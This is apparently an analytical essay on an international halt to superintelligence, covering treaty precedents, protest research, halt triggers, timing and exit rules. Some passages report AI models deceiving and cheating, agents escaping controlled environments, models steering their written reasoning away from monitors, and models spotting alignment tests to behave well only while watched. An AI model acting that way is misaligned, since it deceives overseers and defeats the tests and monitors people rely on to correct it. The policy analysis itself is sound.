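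PauseAI cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for a treaty on AI, and notes that emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. The protocol's trade rules would work well for AI, because AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than CFCs did. The parallel is weaker for substitutes. Companies could still sell existing models and inference-only chips during a halt, but nothing would replace the profits that investors expect from much stronger AI. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

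A government that secretly made CFCs also gained only cheap refrigerators. Because the damage depended on total emissions, a treaty that most countries obeyed prevented most of it. With superintelligence, a single project that broke the rules could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

### The test bans, 1963 to 1996

Nuclear testing is the critics' best example. In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war over the next 13 days. After the crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were both more willing to make a deal.

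The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. They could not agree on inspections, which were needed because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban all others. The treaty ended the three countries' tests in the air, under water and in space.

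The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not slow the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over his generals and the Senate. The treaty also removed ordinary people's main objection to tests, radioactive fallout in their children's milk. Governments did not finish negotiating a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

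The 1963 treaty was also very hard to tighten, because each of the three original members could veto any amendment. In 1991 other members called an amendment conference on extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain blocked the change.

If Kennedy had held out for a full test ban, he would probably have got no ban at all, because the talks had already failed for five years while fallout was at its worst. The partial ban protected people's health, and it improved relations enough to help bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

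For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a law that covers only publicly released models. Developers could keep their strongest systems inside the company and still use them to speed up the next generation, while voters saw fewer alarming products and lost interest. That would be worse than underground testing, which improved weapons that armies already had, because a loss of control could begin with a model that its developer never released.

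### Attempts to settle everything at once

One alternative to small steps, which can stall, is to propose the whole solution at once. The United States did this in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the UN, proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

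The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any system of control began, and neither side would go first. Meanwhile, the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and Soviet scientists were already building their own, which they exploded in 1949. Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan that left his country without the bomb.

A country that leads in AI could repeat the Baruch Plan's mistake by asking its rival to accept inspectors now in return for concessions later. But some conditions are better today. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on advanced AI, satellites can find large data centres, and both governments have long experience of arms control. Baruch had no earlier agreement to build on, nor a smaller one to settle for if his plan failed. After it did, 17 years passed before the nuclear powers signed any limit on testing or building their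 weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a complete ban can lack strong enforcement when it succeeds too easily. It outlawed the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention included no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

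The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Diplomats spent six years trying to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections.

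The Biological Weapons Convention was also a partial measure in one sense. Britain had suggested separating biological weapons from chemical ones because a biological ban would be easier to get, and some governments feared that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons. The convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and they did, but the Chemical Weapons Convention wasn't signed until 1993. Unlike the biological convention, it has inspectors. Hunt, who wants Britain to lead talks on a moratorium, points out that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the chemical convention.

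Governments might find it easy to sign a ban on superintelligence now, since nobody has it to give up. But if they left verification for later, the ban could end up as poorly enforced as the biological convention. Large training runs are currently much easier to find than germ laboratories, so an AI treaty could be better enforced. Governments would also be more tempted to cheat, though, because generals consider AI very useful, whereas they saw little use for anthrax.

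### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

A campaign for a ban might help smaller measures pass even if it fails. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants in the climate experiment first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The group either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Everyone then read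 the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it on a scale up to 100.

| What people read about the first group | Average support for the moderate group |
|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, violent tactics | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, violent tactics | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by about four points. A radical demand had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The radical-demand case is the closest to a campaign that marches and lobbies for a ban on superintelligence. If the four groups of participants were equal in size, the effect in that case could plausibly range from a loss of two points to a gain of five or six.

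The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to all human use of animals, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics.

Other studies differ on whether moderates gain. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave people invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. In a British study of 485 people, moderates gained support when the article also described a violent group. In an American study of 455 people, moderates did not clearly gain, but the violent group lost support by comparison. In surveys before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London, the share of British people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, though something other than the protests may have caused the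 change.

The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit from extreme tactics. It tested a representative sample of 8,001 French people, who read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Support for a more moderate group did not rise.

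Researchers also disagree about whether extreme or disruptive protests harm the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that extreme tactics lowered support for the cause in three American-themed experiments, including one on Black Lives Matter. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, had 1,700 people in Germany read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park or blocked the street beside it. People disliked the blockade, but it did not significantly change their support for the activists' demands. The sample came from social media and a mailing list, so it may not represent Germans in general. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British people, which also found that disruptive protests hurt the activists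 but not the wider movement.

A 2025 review of research on radical flanks by Chamberlain and Madsen found that a radical flank usually either raises or lowers support for moderates, and that violence makes harm to moderates more likely, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. Moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable.

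Nearly all of this research is about tactics. It gives people who want a ban on superintelligence good reason to avoid violence, and probably blockades too. It gives them little reason to hide their goal, because the one experiment that separated demands from tactics found no sign that a radical demand hurt the moderates. Whether a ban counts as radical depends on the audience. Ending all fossil fuel use within a year is far outside public opinion, whereas most Americans tell pollsters they would accept a pause on advanced AI.

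### Asking for a ban or for what can pass

The experiments measured public opinion, but the argument among campaigners is mostly about politicians. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that a modest request can make a warning look insincere. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why supporters who really thought everyone might die would want annual reports. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance described AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness, or a way for big companies to keep out small ones. Soares took this as a sign that they had never heard the real concern.

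Someone who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. Another critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the lobbying against it had come from companies and investors. This is a good objection to strengthening the bill, but a weaker one to explaining the same bill more plainly.

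Soares's other evidence comes from the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication, and five praised it strongly. Several members of Congress praised it too, but none had been willing to do so publicly, so the book's bluntness had mainly changed what politicians said in private.

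Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, worries that a popular campaign could harm the experts who negotiate quietly. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit from a radical flank, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, and thinks this unlikely in AI safety because the same donors may fund both. Simpson and colleagues similarly suggested that opponents could cancel the benefit by persuading the public that the two groups are one. This is already happening in Washington, where David Sacks reportedly dismissed even a draft order on voluntary testing as something "doomers" wanted. But that also suggests that moderates gain little by keeping quiet about extinction, since their opponents will associate them with people who warn about it anyway.

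Leicht's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a popular movement needs a simple, fixed demand, while the right policy on AI keeps changing. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations, their demand would now be nearly unworkable. A demand for proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence would last longer, because it doesn't depend on a particular model or number.

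*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction have done little to mobilise the public, and that campaigns about everyday harms would create more demand for regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. PauseAI's biggest protest, held in London that February, drew about 300 people, according to the same essay.

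Everyday harms may bring in more supporters, but those supporters may leave once the harms are dealt with, as people who marched against fallout did when the test ban stopped it. A government could satisfy people who object to a data centre's noise or to chatbots for children without restricting frontier AI. Campaigners would keep more of these supporters if they connected the harms to a common cause, such as companies releasing systems they don't know how to control. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement did well partly because some groups changed how people thought about the whole problem while others pushed for specific measures.

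Congress offers a small test of whether modest requests are more realistic. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass, but that lawmakers had also struggled to unite around much less sweeping rules. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The members cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. By early December, Congress had not passed the ban or any of the milder bills.

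Modest bills are still more likely to pass than a ban in the next year or two, because more members of both parties already support them. But the evidence doesn't suggest that open calls for a ban are holding them back. It probably makes most sense for separate organisations, with separate donors, to ask for different things, and for anyone who supports a weak law but would prefer a ban to say so.

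### A test for judging a measure in advance

The ozone treaties and the nuclear test bans both began with a limited agreement. The ozone agreements gave companies a reason to want stronger limits, and members could tighten the rules by a vote. The 1963 test ban removed the public's main complaint, and any of three governments could block a change. These cases suggest asking whether a proposed AI law would increase or reduce the pressure for further limits, and how easily it could be tightened, before supporting it as a step towards something stronger.

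The first question about a partial measure is whether it creates something a stronger one would need. That might be a legal power, such as authority to suspend a training run; information officials lacked, such as who owns which chips; or a group of people with a reason to want the next measure. Anything the measure takes away counts against it. A federal law that creates a reporting duty but cancels the states' power to act may leave a future government worse off, which is the main complaint about Anthropic's draft bill.

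The second factor is whether officials can tighten the law without another fight in the legislature. This often depends on details that attract little attention when the law passes.

| Detail | Version that needs a new fight | Version that officials can tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Which training runs the law covers | A fixed number of operations | A number that falls every year unless the regulator objects |
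| State laws | A national maximum | A national minimum |
| Stage of development | Released models only | Training and internal use as well |
| Duration | Expires unless renewed | Lasts until repealed, with regular reviews |
| Changes to a treaty | Every leading member can veto them | A large majority can bind everyone |

By this test, the state disclosure laws are useful but limited, because they produce information without giving any agency power over training. A law that let an agency suspend training runs would do much better, even if the agency never used that power in its first years. The White House Accord is weaker than either, because the companies can drop it.

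Opponents can apply the same test, and they will fight hardest against the laws that are easiest to tighten. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by limiting the fast procedure to chemicals already on its list, so governments knew roughly what they were agreeing to. An AI law could similarly let a regulator lower the threshold for reports and suspensions but leave a general halt to Congress. American courts might also strike down a vague power to tighten the rules, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required Congress to state clearly when it wants an agency to decide matters of great economic importance.

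A regulator that can tighten rules can usually also loosen them, and a president who dislikes AI regulation could appoint officials to do that. Congress could guard against this by letting the regulator lower a threshold on its own but requiring a new law to raise it.

The two questions are easier to apply to laws than to diplomacy, where first steps often require almost nothing. The Vienna Convention set no limits and gave no one the power to impose them. The most useful measure adopted alongside it was a resolution that set a date for talks about limits, which governments could accept because it committed them only to meet. The US–China dialogue on AI has no such date. Both governments could add one without giving up much, and if a serious accident happened before then, their negotiators would already have a meeting scheduled.

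## When should a halt begin, and how would it end?

Even with a law they can tighten, officials would still have to decide when to tighten it into a halt. An early halt would be easier to enforce, because a secret project would start from weaker models and need more chips to build a dangerous one. But it would be harder to win support for, because officials and voters would have seen less to frighten them. Waiting would bring better evidence of danger and better models for safety researchers to study, but by then AI systems might be doing most AI research, or a company might have published a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw.

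### Now or later

A LessWrong essay from summer 2026 argued for pausing as soon as possible. Its author kept meeting people who wanted a pause eventually, but not yet. They thought a later pause would give researchers more capable models to work with. They also thought the world would tolerate only a few months of pausing, so it should save those months for when they mattered most. They feared that a pause with no visible danger would turn the public against AI safety, and many thought current models were not dangerous.

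The author replied that stopping takes time, so anyone who waits for the last safe moment will probably miss it. Nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and waiting until everyone agreed they were dangerous would mean starting very late. A first pause would also make a second more likely, because the machinery for pausing would exist and people would know it could be done.

Readers compared that last claim with the experience of covid. Lockdowns created organised opposition, so governments may find them harder to impose in the next pandemic. But the American programme that sped up covid vaccines developed methods that would be useful again, and a halt to AI research would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown did. One reader thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one. If the United States paused alone while the risk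 was low, and China caught up, the idea of pausing could be discredited for years.

The claim is therefore plausible for a halt that includes China and leaves behind trained inspectors and a register of chips, but weak for one that doesn't. OpenAI's recent pauses offer a little evidence for it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It paused work again in September, though the same worries may have caused both pauses.

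Saving up a few months of pausing for later makes most sense for a company or country acting alone, because it can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. A halt that every competitor joined would not use up anyone's lead in this way.

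The case for starting early is stronger for negotiations than for the halt itself, because a deal with China would take much longer than a domestic order. Some readers thought governments could wait, since officials had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable within days. One guessed that Washington could get 80% of the way to a domestic pause by telling the big companies to stop and settling the details later. The order on Fable, however, did not restrict training.

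The remaining argument for waiting is that better models would help research. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose pointed out that before GPT-3, people working on alignment had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have brought back those conditions. A halt now would waste less time, since today's models already deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can examine. But the next model will always be more useful to study than the present one, so anyone who wants to wait should say when they would stop waiting.

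### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

In a conditional pause, governments agree on the trigger now, and the halt begins when a model or an event meets it. In an example a supporter gave in 2023, evaluators would test whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. If it could complete 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop making it more capable until the developer could show that the danger would not arise. Regulators would set the threshold well below the dangerous level, because evaluators can only test a model that already exists.

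Such an agreement can attract governments that disagree about how close the danger is. A government that thinks the danger is decades away gives up nothing in the near term by signing. But if someone does reach the trigger, that government will have the most reason to deny it.

A trigger based on capability depends on noisy measurements. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the trigger were 24 hours, the developer could cite the 12-hour estimate to oppose a halt, and a worried government could cite the 66-hour upper bound to demand one. The developer might also cite *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks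 in real work than benchmarks suggest. Governments would have to decide in advance which end of the range counts. Pretraining loss is more precise, but it has the weaknesses that Kaplan described.

A trigger based on an incident would be the easiest for voters to understand. But a company that knows its report could stop the whole industry has a strong reason to describe a model's escape as an ordinary software fault. A country that has fallen behind has a reason to exaggerate an accident in the leading country. Embedded evaluators who reported directly to both governments would make either kind of dishonesty harder.

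A halt triggered by the rate of progress would target recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR investigated the company from inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold.

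The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the same figures in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later, with little help from AI systems doing research. If a treaty required a halt once AI had doubled the pace of research, both sides of a dispute over whether this had happened could find a respectable expert to support them.

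The choice of test also affects whether a halt would begin. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A company that could choose the measure would choose the fourth to avoid a halt. It could also hide its fastest-improving models.

Using several triggers would help, but governments would have to choose how to combine them. Suppose each of three triggers has a 60% chance of catching a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent.

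| Rule for stopping | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger, used alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 3% |

Real triggers would do worse, because all three would rely partly on the same companies' data. People who fear extinction will prefer the second rule, but a government that expects false alarms will be slower to sign it. A compromise would be to stop for perhaps 60 days after any one trigger, and for longer if a second trigger confirmed the danger.

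### How much time would there be to decide?

The time between a warning and a dangerous model may be shrinking. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732, and Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. The table shows how long the remaining drop would take at each rate, and at the average rate between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

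| Yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.732 to 0.70 | Time from 0.732 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (until February 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.057 (average since GPT-3.5) | 7 months | 11 months |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |

At the recent rate, OpenAI could reach 0.70 in about as much time as passed between its disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the Senate hearing.

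The analysis cannot show why loss began to fall faster or whether the faster fall will continue. It covers one company's models, tested on that company's own code. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall was partly OpenAI catching up, and the middle row of the table is a better guide.

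The measurements are also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and thezvi notes that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. A steady fall in loss also doesn't mean a steady gain in ability. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

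Even seven months would be very little time to negotiate a halt. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, even though guidelines had already been written and much less was at stake. So even if gw is right, there is still a case for agreeing on a trigger now. That case would be stronger if Pachocki is right that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to make it safe to use all of that speed.

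### Keeping a halt in place

A ten-year halt that began in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections. If each had a 20% chance of producing a president who ended it, the halt would have about an even chance of lasting. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after one change of president. Xi Jinping would be in his eighties by 2037, and a successor might think differently about AI. A law passed by Congress would help on the American side, because it would still bind companies if a president abandoned the agreement.

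Arms control treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A country with enough chips could complete a huge AI training run in about a month, so notice would protect the other side only if the chips stayed under inspection until the notice period ended. Both countries could then resume at the same time, which would make leaving less attractive to a government that hoped for a head start.

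AI progress would continue during a halt. Secret research could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, as efficiency gains already do. Belrose adds that a halt on training alone wouldn't stop existing models from improving, because faster chips would let them try many answers and check their own work.

Belrose worries most that when the limits lift, AI might improve too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes between one model and the next. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could suddenly use all of it. Governments could instead raise the limits gradually. Doubling them every six months would spread a 16-fold increase over two years. But Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, particularly if a country outside the agreement were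 catching up.

Halting the production of training chips as well would remove much of this problem, and the hardwired pause is designed to do that. In 2023, some supporters of a later pause hoped to avoid the problem because they expected progress to have slowed by the time the pause ended. The figures from 2026 suggest that progress is speeding up instead.

### Rules for ending a halt

| Exit rule | Who decides | Main weakness |
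|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The governments, when they sign | It ends whether or not AI is safe |
| Safety milestone | Evaluators | A developer may pass the test without solving the problem |
| Scientific consensus | A panel of experts | A few appointees could block it |
| Public consent | Voters or parliaments | The answer depends on the question, and China has no competitive elections |
| Supervised resumption | Governments and inspectors, step by step | Each approval creates pressure for the next |

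A halt with a fixed term is probably the easiest to sign, because each government knows the most it can lose. But as the end approaches, neither has much future cooperation to protect, so both will prepare to race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided a sudden end by requiring its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it. It came into force in 1970, and they made it permanent in 1995. An AI halt could continue after its first term unless both governments agreed to end it. That would make it more durable, but it would also give each government a veto over the other's return to development, and the country in the lead may refuse to accept that.

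A safety milestone fits the purpose of a halt better than a date does. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Those tools are already becoming less reliable. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to.

Passing today's alignment tests would not be enough to justify lifting a halt, because a model that recognises an alignment test can behave well until the test is over. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

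The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would require both scientific consensus and public support before a halt could end. If 18 members of a 20-member panel had to agree, any government that appointed three of them could prevent a restart. Requiring public support would give American voters a veto that Chinese citizens lacked, and the Chinese government might suspect that the US government would use it selectively. These rules guard well against restarting too early, but a government that eventually wants superintelligence may see them as a permanent ban and decline to sign.

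Supervised resumption would begin with one or two monitored sites. Governments might let these sites double the size of their largest training run, study the result for several months, and return to the previous level if something went wrong. This limits the burst of development after a halt, but it requires approval rules that governments could put off writing under a simple halt. The most acceptable combination is probably a minimum term of a few years followed by supervised steps, with a safety milestone for each. Governments would then know when they could first ask to restart, but approval would not be guaranteed.

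### Objections to a long halt

Belrose opposed a pause whether or not governments could achieve one. If a pause left some countries out, the least cautious researchers would move to those countries or rent computers there, and law-abiding companies would look for loopholes. The countries that had stopped might be tempted to attack those that hadn't. A worldwide pause would avoid this, but Belrose thinks its enforcers would need so much power that it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. As chips improved, the enforcers would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and a later dictator could inherit the whole system.

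A reader in the same 2023 debate listed ten powers that might build advanced AI and gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to join a halt. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in ten million chance that all ten agree. Another reader replied that the decisions are not independent, because all ten would be responding to the same facts. If there is a 15% chance that evidence of danger convinces everyone, and each country would then have a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is about 9%.

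The best reply to the fear of tyranny is that governments could also restrict chip improvements and AI research, which should be much easier than policing every computer on Earth. Watching the fairly small number of people able to do that research would be intrusive, but far short of a global police state. Belrose's objection is therefore fairly weak against a ten-year halt that also limits chips, though it becomes strong if dangerous training can ever be done on ordinary computers. The objection also affects who would sign, because neither the United States nor China will accept a world authority with its own police. An agreement that leaves enforcement to each government, with inspectors from the other, has a better chance.

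Matthew Barnett, another critic in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause might never end. He argued that if AI research and chips kept improving, only a global police state could maintain the pause, and he thought the evidence of a coming catastrophe was far too weak to justify such a state. An endless pause could also be a disaster, he argued, by holding back technology in general. A reader in the 2026 debate argued that officials might let a pause continue indefinitely because an agency created to stop AI would behave like nuclear regulators. Those regulators are blamed for accidents but get little credit for cheap electricity, so they have every reason to keep refusing approval.

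One reply to Barnett is that progress would continue during a halt, because people could still develop other technologies, including ways to make humans more intelligent. This is less reassuring to people who expect those technologies to take many decades. A better safeguard is to have a body other than the agency enforcing the halt decide when to restart, and to require that body to explain its refusals at fixed intervals. Governments that share Barnett's fear are unlikely to sign without a safeguard like this.

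People who would die during a long halt have the most to lose from it. The delay to cancer cures from an 18-month pause came up on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September 2026. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so if superintelligence could immediately cure every cancer, the pause would result in 15 million avoidable deaths. Under the same generous assumption about every cause of death, a ten-year halt would result in about 600 million.

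Those numbers are enormous, but a catastrophe could kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If only their lives count, and all count equally, an 18-month pause that delayed only a cure for cancer would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. A ten-year halt that delayed an end to all death would have to cut it by about 7 points. Someone who thinks a long halt would reduce the risk from 20% to 10% should therefore accept it, but someone who expects a reduction from 3% to 1% should prefer a short one. Including future generations would strengthen the case for a halt.

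The actual harm to patients would be smaller, because scientists could keep using existing models and narrow medical systems. Governments could explicitly exempt these uses and fund more medical research during the halt. They would still have to explain to sick people why a possible cure must wait, which would be easier for a two-year halt with a review at the end than for an open-ended one.
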